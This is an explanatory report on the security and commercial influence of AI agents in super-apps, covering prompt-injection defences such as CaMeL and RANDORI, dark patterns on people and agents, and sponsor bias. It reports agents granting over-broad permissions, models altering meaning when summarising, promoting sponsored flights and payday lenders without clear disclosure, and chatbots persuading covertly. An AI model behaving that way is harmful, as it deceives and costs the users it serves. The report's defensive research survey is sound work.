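The most effective single measure was a sentence in the user's request that forbade new permissions and the use of personal data from other apps. General principles about using as little data as possible had almost no effect. Ruth couldn't include such a ban when asking for a dinner, because the agent has to take Daniel's allergy from a chat and give it to the restaurant.

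Most of the defences worked best against lasting access, probably because pressing "Allow" is a distinct and recognisable step, whereas typing a number into a form looks like ordinary work. But *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a test on five Android apps, found that agents without help handled permission requests inconsistently, and their decisions varied with the task and with who was asking. Some stricter set-ups also rejected permissions the task needed.

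The other three defences hide the source app's content from the agent, which can also prevent it from reporting a bank balance when its owner asks. Blocking screenshots cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 54.0%, stopping all attacks on HarmonyOS and none on the iPhone. Hiding the text that apps expose through accessibility tools made no difference, and combining the two was no better than blocking screenshots alone.

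### Permissions for one task

An agent checking a refund doesn't need to open the bank app, so it could start the task without access to that app. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out the permissions from the text of each task when the agent receives it. The agent can't misuse a login it was never given, however clever the attack. This approach goes further than Muse's time limits, because Ruth wouldn't have to choose the permissions herself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that such fine-grained control is still uncommon in practice.

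In the simplest version, a language model picks the tools a task needs before the agent starts. Several groups have tried this filter on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection with office, chat, travel and banking tasks. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), it cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 6.5% without reducing task completion. In *The Same Zero* (2026), it stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. In *NOMOS* (2026), it let 11.8% of attacks through, and task completion fell from 79.2% to 58.3%.

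These tests used different models and tasks, so a single figure for this defence would mean little. The losses occur because the filter selects tools once for the whole task and can remove one that turns out to be necessary. *NOMOS* instead turns written rules into a check on each action. That check stopped every attack in its test and reduced task completion by 8.3 percentage points.

A defence that stops most prompt injections may not stop malicious apps. Progent, a system that limits which tools an agent may use and how, let through only 5.4% of AgentDojo attacks in a comparison by *Kairos* (2026). MobiBound's check on data transfers and permissions is adapted from Progent, and 65.8% of attacks got past it. The adaptation may be weaker than the original, but the attacks also differ. An AgentDojo attack usually tries to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task, while MobiBound's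 apps present the theft as a step towards completing it.

Task-based permissions also help less when the task is broad. Permissions for the dinner would reopen most of the twelve flows, so protecting Ruth's clinic appointment would still require control over which details go where.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Debenedetti and colleagues published a design for such control, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea of separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. It would handle the dinner as follows:

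1. A planning model reads Ruth's request but none of her messages. It writes a short program: get an evening and any dietary needs from Daniel's messages, check the calendar, book a table, and write to Daniel.
2. A quarantined model reads Daniel's messages. It can return values such as "Friday at seven" and "no shellfish", but it can't take any action.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its origin and the people who may receive it.
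4. Before the program books, pays or sends anything, the software compares the tags with a policy for that action. The policy could let the restaurant have Daniel's allergy but keep it out of a group chat.

If a stranger's message tells the agent to forward Ruth's payment records, the agent won't do so, because the planning model never reads the message and the program contains no such step. The stranger might still supply a false account number, but a payment policy should be able to use the tags to reject numbers from untrusted messages. In the refund example, the program would not need to open the bank app, so the agent would probably report that it couldn't get the refund status. However, CaMeL was not among the defences tested with MobiBound.

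With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. In the *Kairos* comparison, only 0.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed just 40.4% of ordinary tasks, whereas an undefended agent completed more than 80%. Many legitimate tasks depend on untrusted data. Ahn and Lee examined the sensitive details, such as recipients and amounts, in the correct solutions to AgentDojo's tasks. By their broader count, 44 of 81 appeared only in the user's files, messages and other data, not in the request. A policy that rejects such details would also block legitimate requests such as "pay the bill in this file".

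### RANDORI: recovering the lost tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a program sends an email only when a bank balance is above some amount, even an empty email reveals that the balance is above it. CaMeL blocks the direct form of this leak but misses an indirect one, in which the program first records the result of the balance check in another value that CaMeL fails to tag. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks data, so repeated attempts can leak a secret bit by bit.

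The researchers' own agent, RANDORI, runs entirely inside a small programming language in which every value carries labels, such as "secret" or "untrusted". Anything computed from a secret value is also secret. They proved that programs in this language cannot pass secrets to public outputs, apart from what someone could infer from whether a program finishes. The proof-checking software Lean has verified the proof. The guarantee still depends on developers labelling data sources correctly and putting checks on sensitive actions.

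RANDORI recovers many of the lost tasks in two ways. It first tests its program on an artificial account, where it can read error messages and fix the program without touching outside data. The planning model can also "endorse" a particular untrusted value, or accept it for a sensitive action. The model must write any endorsement into the program before the agent reads real data, so an attacker's message can't trigger one.

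Garby and colleagues compared both systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The ranges below cover the different models they used.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7–70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | 54.2–62.5% | 0 of 864 |
| RANDORI | 64.6–75.0% | 2 of 1,296 |

RANDORI completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and about as many as CaMeL with them off. The comparison covers only 16 banking tasks, each tried three times, so the completion rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The fixed plan evidently provides much of the protection, since CaMeL stopped over 99% of attacks even with its policies off. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the honest program had no step the attacker could use.

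In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had already replaced the file's contents. Tracking can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one if both come from the source the user named. If the restaurant's page listed $184 instead of $84, the tags would correctly show that the amount came from the restaurant.

### When everything becomes secret

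Labels tend to accumulate. Once an agent has read about Ruth's clinic appointment, a cautious system treats everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly containing medical information, and may block a harmless message to Daniel. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this "label creep" in simulations without live models. Dividing the work among more agents, so that fewer of them saw the secret, reduced the problem but did not remove it, and created more connections to monitor. The system eventually needs a safe way to remove labels, for example by confirming that "Ruth is free on Friday" reveals nothing about the clinic.

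A system can ask the user for approval instead of blocking an action. *Flowsh* (2026), a data-tracking tool for agents that work through a computer's command line, notes that blocking without an approval step can stop harmless work. But each request adds to the approval fatigue that Muse's designers tried to avoid. Everyday knowledge tasks also took 25% longer with *Flowsh* and used 55% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

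Agents that tap on screens, like those in MobiBound, are even harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to desktop programs, where the planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear without seeing any. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete unprotected, the protected version completed 31 in a single attempt and 62 within five. Foerster and colleagues left out the data policies because a click can do anything from closing a window to paying a bill. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could therefore still lead the agent to an attacker's website.

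### Could a single platform owner do better?

A platform owner has a clear technical advantage in keeping tags attached to data, since tags are useful only if every program that handles the data passes them on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how, when several CaMeL agents work together, one agent can pass on text that contains an attack and the next agent's planning model can read it as an instruction. If Ruth's agent, the restaurant's and the bank's came from three companies, the tags could be lost at each handover. Tencent could keep them attached from a WeChat chat until a mini-program receives the data.

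Tencent also controls how Xiaowei acts. Policies are much easier to write for a skill's named functions than for taps on a screen, though automatic mode would lose much of this advantage.

The maker of an operating system could do something similar for separate apps. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies Android so that an agent sees a placeholder instead of a card number. A protected part of the system holds the real number, fills it in after approval, and tracks where it goes. The approval request can show where the data comes from, who will receive it and why. The design passed all five of its security checks, but the checks used only one payment app, which the researchers had built and labelled for the purpose. Most real apps would lack these labels.

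Cruder tracking can make an agent nearly useless. Ahn and Lee modified Android to record which apps an agent had recently read and to withhold its messages if any of those apps was untrusted. In one set of trials, this blocked all 19 attacks, but it also blocked all 20 harmless messages. Android's accessibility data didn't identify which website the text inside an app came from, so an advertisement looked as trustworthy as the app displaying it. The browser component has that information, and a company that controls both the browser component and the operating system could pass the information between them.

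None of this protects Ruth from the company that runs the tracking. Tencent could stop a dishonest restaurant from getting her bank balance and still use her chats to decide which restaurant to show her.

Preventing lasting access is easier and requires no tracking. Wu and colleagues recommend that the user confirm any broader access in a way the agent can't imitate. Google, Apple and Huawei could make their permission screens respond only to a person's touch. Ruth might still press "Allow" for a malicious app, but she would at least see the request. The rule would not cover the permissions WeChat gives its mini-programs, because Android treats all mini-programs as part of WeChat. Tencent would have to adopt the rule itself.

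## Dark patterns: how interfaces steer people and agents

Even if only a person's touch can grant a permission, that person still has to read a screen whose designer may benefit from a "yes". Researchers have measured how much such designs change people's choices and, more recently, the choices of AI agents that shop and browse for them.

### Experiments on people

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 Americans an identity theft protection plan that was free for six months and then billed monthly. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the offer.

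| Version | What people saw | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | A recommended "Accept" button, and extra steps to decline | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The same, plus timed screens about identity theft and a confusing final question | 41.9% |

Of every 42 people who accepted the aggressive version, about 31 would probably have declined on the plain screen, so a company that recorded all 42 as willing customers would be wrong about roughly three in four. Tripling the monthly price, from $2.99 to $8.99, made hardly any difference. Unlike the aggressive version, the mild one mostly didn't annoy people, so a company could use it to double its sign-ups without provoking many complaints.

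In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining were among the most effective.

### When the seller already has the card

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023 over sign-ups for Prime, its paid membership. Amazon offered Prime during checkout, when it already had customers' payment details. Joining took only one more click, so it was easy to do without noticing.

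According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the FTC alleged that about 35 million people had enrolled unknowingly and that Amazon's internal documents often referred to "accidental" sign-ups. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes a decline button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping" and a long cancellation process known as "Iliad".

Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled in September 2025, days after the trial began, so the jury never decided the remaining claims. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that Amazon must also disclose the terms clearly and obtain customers' express informed consent. Smith's *Amazon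 to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025) reports that Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said it had always followed the law.

In a super-app, or with an agent that can pay, every screen resembles that checkout because Ruth's card is always available and one careless tap can cost her money.

### Agents on the same kinds of screens

An agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, so using one might help people avoid dark patterns. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding dark patterns to 55 live websites and writing 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza. They compared 29 people with five agents, which ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and, in two cases, Claude Sonnet 4. Most participants believed the patterns came from the websites themselves.

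People avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no statistically significant difference overall. Both groups usually resisted guilt-inducing buttons and false claims of popularity. They did much worse with preselected options, which people avoided 44% of the time and agents 13–37%. The human participants were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online, so other people might do worse.

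Agents that received both a page's code and a picture of it found the faint close buttons on pop-up advertisements more often than agents that received only a picture. However, two of the three agents given the code were more likely to click on an advertisement disguised as an ordinary button, perhaps because their software outlined the button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

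In a larger test, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), agents did far worse than people. The researchers set 600 tasks on websites they had generated and 100 on saved copies of real ones. They compared 200 people with six agents, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. On the generated sites, the agents completed at least 98% of tasks without the dark patterns, but only 20–37% with them.

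For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built four websites and tested agents on 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern. Six agents running on GPT-4o fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average. Three of the agents also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results depended on both the model and the agent software.

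| Test | Agents fell for the pattern | People fell for the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SusBench | 32–38% | 32.5% |
| DECEPTICON, generated sites | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON, saved real sites | 55–71% | 33% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 12–72% | Not tested |

People did about equally well in the first two tests, so the patterns in DECEPTICON were probably not much harder for a human to spot. Some of the gap for agents may come from how Cuvin and colleagues built their sites. They had an agent attempt each task and used the result to make the pattern harder, which could favour tricks that work on agents. But this doesn't explain the similar results on saved copies of real sites.

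Whether a dark pattern works may also depend on the kind of decision. False popularity claims rarely worked in SusBench, where a typical one promoted a free trial that the user hadn't requested. In DECEPTICON, the claims could be about the products an agent was choosing between, and they worked on agents in 60–94% of cases and on people in 18%. An agent told to buy "the best air fryer" has some reason to treat popularity as evidence of quality. Ruth's agent would be easier to steer if she asked for "somewhere nice" than if she named the restaurant.

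### Extra items and wrong totals

Some newer models are much better at ignoring pop-ups but still miss changes to the bill. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, gave five models 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. They first warned the models only that websites might not be trustworthy. GPT-5.1 never clicked on a standard pop-up. But whenever it reached the checkout, it paid for items the site had slipped into the cart and paid totals the site had raised by 20%, which would turn Ruth's $84 bill into $100.80.

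Detailed instructions to check the cart and the total reduced how often GPT-5.1 paid for unwanted items to 11% of cases, but it still paid every inflated total. When items were slipped into the cart, the instructions also reduced the share of tasks it completed from 53% to 9%. An ordinary program that adds up the prices would be a more reliable check than a reminder to the model.

Shi and colleagues also had a language model write pop-ups to match the user's goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on all of these, compared with 62% of the standard ones. The language model wrote them from the user's request alone. A platform owner could also draw on Ruth's chats and past purchases, and offer her agent "a shellfish-free table for two on Friday".

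### Do stronger models resist better?

In the 2025 tests, greater ability didn't protect agents from dark patterns and often made them more vulnerable. Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of the Qwen2.5-VL model and found that 38.5% of the patterns worked on the smallest and 73.7% on the largest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason for longer, the share that worked on it rose from 37.6% to 71.2%.

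Part of this increase comes from agents getting far enough to be tricked. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of tasks, and in at least half its attempts it neither succeeded nor fell for the pattern. Ersoy and colleagues also saw in recordings that their weaker agents often got stuck before the deceptive step, and so had no chance to resist it.

Longer reasoning can also lead an agent to fall for a dark pattern. In one DECEPTICON task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it sold out. With little time to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different air fryer. With more time, it also closed the pop-up, but later decided that the promotion might indicate a good product and bought Air Fryer B.

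Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *CAVEAT*. They built nine online marketplaces with a single best product for each request, then added eight common ways of steering customers, including sponsored listings, discounts and late fees, without making any false statements about the products. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of trials on the neutral sites and 17.3% on those with steering. The study had no human comparison.

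In the general shopping marketplace, every version of GPT-5 scored 0% under steering. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.7% with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. Both results may therefore be right, since greater ability seems to have given little protection until quite recently and now gives some. Newer models may do better still.

Even so, when the marketplace had more than 2,000 products, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best one in 90% of trials on the neutral version but in none of the 50 trials on the steering version. The steering worked because the agent accepted a decent product near the top and never went past the first of 88 pages of results.

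Li and colleagues reduced this failure by changing the agent's procedure. The agent first wrote down what the user had requested, and it had a tool for checking whether it had searched enough before buying. With these changes, the same model bought the best product in 80% of trials on the large marketplace. Similar advice in its instructions raised the rate to only 13.3%.

### Models that produce dark patterns themselves

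An agent can also manipulate its user without help from a website. For DarkBench (2025), Kran and colleagues sent 660 prompts to 14 language models and looked for six kinds of manipulation in the replies:

- flattering the user or agreeing too readily
- claiming human feelings or experiences
- trying to keep the user talking
- favouring the developer's own products
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", which here means changing the meaning of a text while rewriting or summarising it.

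*Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, reports that 48% of the models' replies contained dark patterns. Sneaking was the most common, at 79% of replies to prompts that tested for it, and flattery was the least common, at 13%. The prompts were meant to draw out dark patterns, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. The models tested are also now old.

Sneaking matters more once an agent carries messages between people. If Daniel wrote "anywhere is fine" and the agent told Ruth that he hoped for somewhere special, she might approve a more expensive restaurant for a reason he never gave. The attempts to keep users talking resemble Muse's built-in prompts to re-engage people between sessions.

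Models can also put dark patterns into the software they write. Guo and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 consistently included them in websites without being asked to and without giving a warning. A small restaurant that used a model to build its mini-program could unintentionally end up with a misleading booking page.

Users may not object to dark patterns. *Siren Song* (2026), a study of 34 people summarised in *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)*, found that participants came to see these patterns as normal and even helpful. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often an agent manipulates people.

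### What a permission screen can do to an agent

Agents sometimes answer permission screens for their users. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how the screen's design affects the agents' answers. Each screen let the agent grant a narrow permission that was enough for the task, grant a broader one, or refuse. At a shop's checkout, for example, the narrow option let the agent enter the payment password for that order only.

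The options kept the same wording and effect, and only their appearance or which one was preselected changed. The table shows how often three models chose the narrow permission on screens that asked for one thing.

| Screen | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88% | 72% | 82% |
| Broad option highlighted | 64% | 20% | 40% |
| Broad option selected in advance | 46% | 12% | 38% |
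| Broad option highlighted and selected | 40% | 12% | 26% |
| Narrow option selected in advance | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The agents completed at least 92% of tasks on the screens that favoured the broad option. Their users would have received the photo or order they wanted with no sign that the agent had given away too much, and completion rates alone would not reveal the problem.

When Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, the strongest of the three models, first work out the narrowest permission the task needed, it chose correctly in 98–100% of cases on these screens. This self-check was not enough for the two smaller models. The researchers then used a second check by a model that read the text of the options but never saw the screen, so colours and preselected boxes couldn't influence it. With that check, all three models chose correctly in at least 96% of cases.

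### One request, two designs

Suppose an agent needs to contact Daniel and pay for dinner, and its owner shows Ruth a permission screen. Here are two ways to design it.

| | Neutral version | Steering version |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | "Daniel only", "All contacts" or "None", with nothing selected | "All contacts", switched on |
| Payments | "This dinner, up to $100", "Any purchase" or "None", with nothing selected | "Any purchase", switched on |
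| Agreeing | A separate answer for each | One bright "Continue" button for both |
| Refusing | "None" looks like the other choices | A faint "Not now" link, and the request returns tomorrow |
| Withdrawing | One tap on the same screen | Five pages into the settings, with a warning on each |

If Ruth wants the agent to pay but not to see all her contacts, bundling the two permissions forces her to agree to both or arrange the dinner herself. None of these experiments measured the effect of bundling alone. The closest evidence on people comes from cookie banners, where removing the opt-out button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points in an experiment that Guo and colleagues describe. For agents, Wang and colleagues tested screens with two permissions. GPT-6 Luna got both right every time on the neutral version, but only 80% of the time when the broad options were highlighted and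 selected. Qwen3.5-9B rarely got both right on either version.

The evidence on defaults is much stronger. People in SusBench missed preselected options more than half the time, so Ruth could easily leave both switches on. Letting her agent handle the screen might not help, since agents did no better.

Repeated requests are harder to test, and Guo and colleagues left them out because they have no fixed design. They work because each request is another chance for the user to agree. If Ruth has a 10% chance of agreeing each time, and each answer is independent, the chance that she agrees at least once in ten requests is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real answers aren't independent, because she may get annoyed and refuse more firmly, or give in to make the requests stop. But the screen asks again the day after she refuses, while a single agreement stays in effect until she finds the setting to change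 it.

Ruth may have difficulty finding how to withdraw the permission, as Amazon's customers did when they tried to cancel Prime. In DECEPTICON, obstacles of this kind worked on 44% of people and 86–100% of agents. If Ruth told her agent to withdraw the permission, it could well give up or accept a compromise she didn't want. European data-protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and the steering version of the interface would clearly violate that requirement.

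A screen that preselects the narrow permission may be better than the neutral version. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents chose correctly more often with this default, and it would also protect a person who taps through without reading. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed only 64% of its tasks with it. Somebody also has to decide what "narrow" means for each task, and an owner that profits from broad access would be a poor choice.

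An operating system could draw the permission screen, as Android and iOS already do when an app asks for access to the phone's contacts. The app then can't change the buttons or preselect options, although it can still show a persuasive message first. But Tencent designs the permission screens inside WeChat, and Meta designs those inside Muse.

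## When the agent recommends, sells or persuades

Even when a permission screen has no tricks, the agent still chooses which restaurant to show Ruth. The company behind the agent may earn more from one restaurant than from another, and it can favor the more profitable one through the ranking, the wording of the advice or the training of the model.

### What the platform owner earns

Suppose two restaurants suit Ruth and Daniel equally well, and dinner costs $84 at one and $60 at the other. A platform owner that charges sellers 1% for handling payments would earn 84 cents or 60 cents, so it has little reason to care which one Ruth picks. If the more expensive restaurant also pays a 10% commission on bookings, the owner earns $9.24 there. It would then make $8.64 more by sending Ruth to the restaurant that costs her $24 more.

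Tencent earns money from both advertising and payments. Before Xiaowei, a WeChat user who wanted a coffee had to search for a shop, scan a code, open a link from a friend or return to a mini-program she had used recently. Now she can ask Xiaowei in one sentence and, as 虎嗅网 points out, the platform helps decide which mini-program gets the order. Shops she would have seen along the way lose the chance to attract her.

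Tencent's advertising business brought in 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Analysts worried that one-sentence orders to an agent would replace profitable ad views, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said they would not. 虎嗅网 expects merchants to compete for the agent's recommendation instead of the user's attention. Users can't see a payment that moves a shop up the agent's list, so they can't skip it as they would an advertisement. Tencent has not announced any such payments.

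Xiaowei leaves merchants to handle orders and has no shop of its own to favour. ByteDance and Alibaba have a more direct conflict of interest, because they have connected their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, to their own shopping services.

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI, its chatbot, to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics, and it initially excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the change.

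Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems is stricter than its policy for Meta AI. A remark about a quiet dinner for two could affect Ruth's ads if she types it to Meta AI but not to Muse, and she could easily confuse the two. The promise also covers only the ads she sees elsewhere, not which restaurant Muse recommends. Most people use Muse for free, so Meta has to cover its costs in some other way. A commission on purchases would give Meta a direct interest in what they buy.

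*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms that sell both subscriptions and advertising, notes that the capability that makes a model useful can also make its advertising more valuable. For example, an agent that knows Ruth wants a table on Friday and can charge her card would be especially valuable to advertisers.

### What agents buy without a sponsor

An agent may favour some sellers even if nobody has told it to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied what drives agents' choices by building a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines.

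All three models favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change this. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data, which is closer to what an agent inside a super-app would receive from a merchant's skill.

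The table shows what two labels did to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents discounted the label that disclosed a payment but relied heavily on the badge the platform awards. The researchers estimated that a product with the "Overall Pick" badge could cost 65–138% more, depending on the AI model, and sell just as well. A platform that wanted to sell influence over agents would therefore do better to sell its endorsement than a labelled ad.

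Sellers can also adapt to buying agents. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent. The rewrite made no significant difference in three-quarters of cases, but the largest gain was 23.6 percentage points of market share.

In a real market, businesses may have agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, including Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant with the right dishes and amenities at the lowest price. It searched for businesses, messaged their agents, received offers and paid.

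Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models tended to take the first offer. They chose it 60–100% of the time and in many cases almost never chose the third, which gave the business that replied first an advantage of roughly 10 to 30 times. Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

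A platform owner could exploit this habit by sending Ruth's request to a partner restaurant a second before the others. The published ranking and the model's instructions might still look fair. Both experiments used models from 2025, so it is uncertain how much of the bias remains in current agents. However, the *CAVEAT* tests of newer models found a similar tendency to settle for a decent product near the top of the list.

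### Models told to favour a sponsor

The company that runs an agent can also instruct it to promote certain sellers. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated another group's test of such instructions on twelve models. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500–700.

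Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user instead asked to book the cheaper airline by name, the models still brought up the sponsored flight in more than 40% of trials, and in about 70% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The researchers also had the models promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, to a user in financial distress. The OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search, which could also have counted warnings against a lender, but a manual check suggested this was rare.

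Users could defend against the flight promotion by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When they did, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1.0% of trials, and the OpenAI models never recommended it. Ruth could ask for the same kind of table, but it would help only if the agent had both restaurants to compare. If the platform had already dropped the $60 restaurant from the list, even an accurate table would leave it out.

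### Did shoppers notice?

The flight test had no human participants, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect on 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted.

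The last column scores how well people identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
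| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the agent to persuade people did. Only 22.3% of people in that group reported any bias. Instructing the agent to hide its persuasion made the persuasion less effective but also harder to detect.

The labels and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may see that a book is sponsored and still treat the chatbot's argument for it as neutral advice. Labels might affect trust more than choices. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement made people trust the AI less.

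The persuasive chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books. But their successful conversations stood out more for how they described the other books, such as with a small caveat or a short, flat description. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the experiment can't prove that the tactics caused people's choices. An agent could use the same approach on Ruth without saying anything false, by mentioning that the $60 restaurant gets noisy on Fridays and leaving out that the $84 one does too.

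An agent can also influence the choice before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test without human participants to examine the questions a shopping agent asks. If the agent asks Ruth whether she would like a river view but not what her budget is, her own answers will lead to the expensive restaurant.

Participants in the e-book experiment showed little sign of regretting their choices. They could keep the book or take $1, and the groups kept their books at similar rates. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion.

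However, the experiment was not well suited to finding harm. The sponsored books came from the same search results as the others, and participants were not spending their own money. A real sponsor has to recover its fee, perhaps through a higher price. The book test had no large price difference, and the flight test, which did, had no human participants, so neither shows how often people would follow an agent's recommendation to a restaurant that costs $24 more.

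### Raising money and changing minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders. One experiment included 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

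The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and found no detectable effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

In related experiments on political issues, AI also did better than elite debaters, including four world champions, apparently because it supplied more information. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

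An agent could easily give Ruth ten reasons for choosing the $84 restaurant, and she is unlikely to check them all. But these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them, for about ten minutes in the donation experiment, and most people don't use an agent that way.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a full-featured chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

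- One group used an ordinary version for eight weeks.
- Another used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The last group used the ordinary version, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The single open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, a result compatible with no change. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

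The chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy, 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot never encountered the topic. More exposure didn't seem to make it much more persuasive. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings to raise the topic had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds more.

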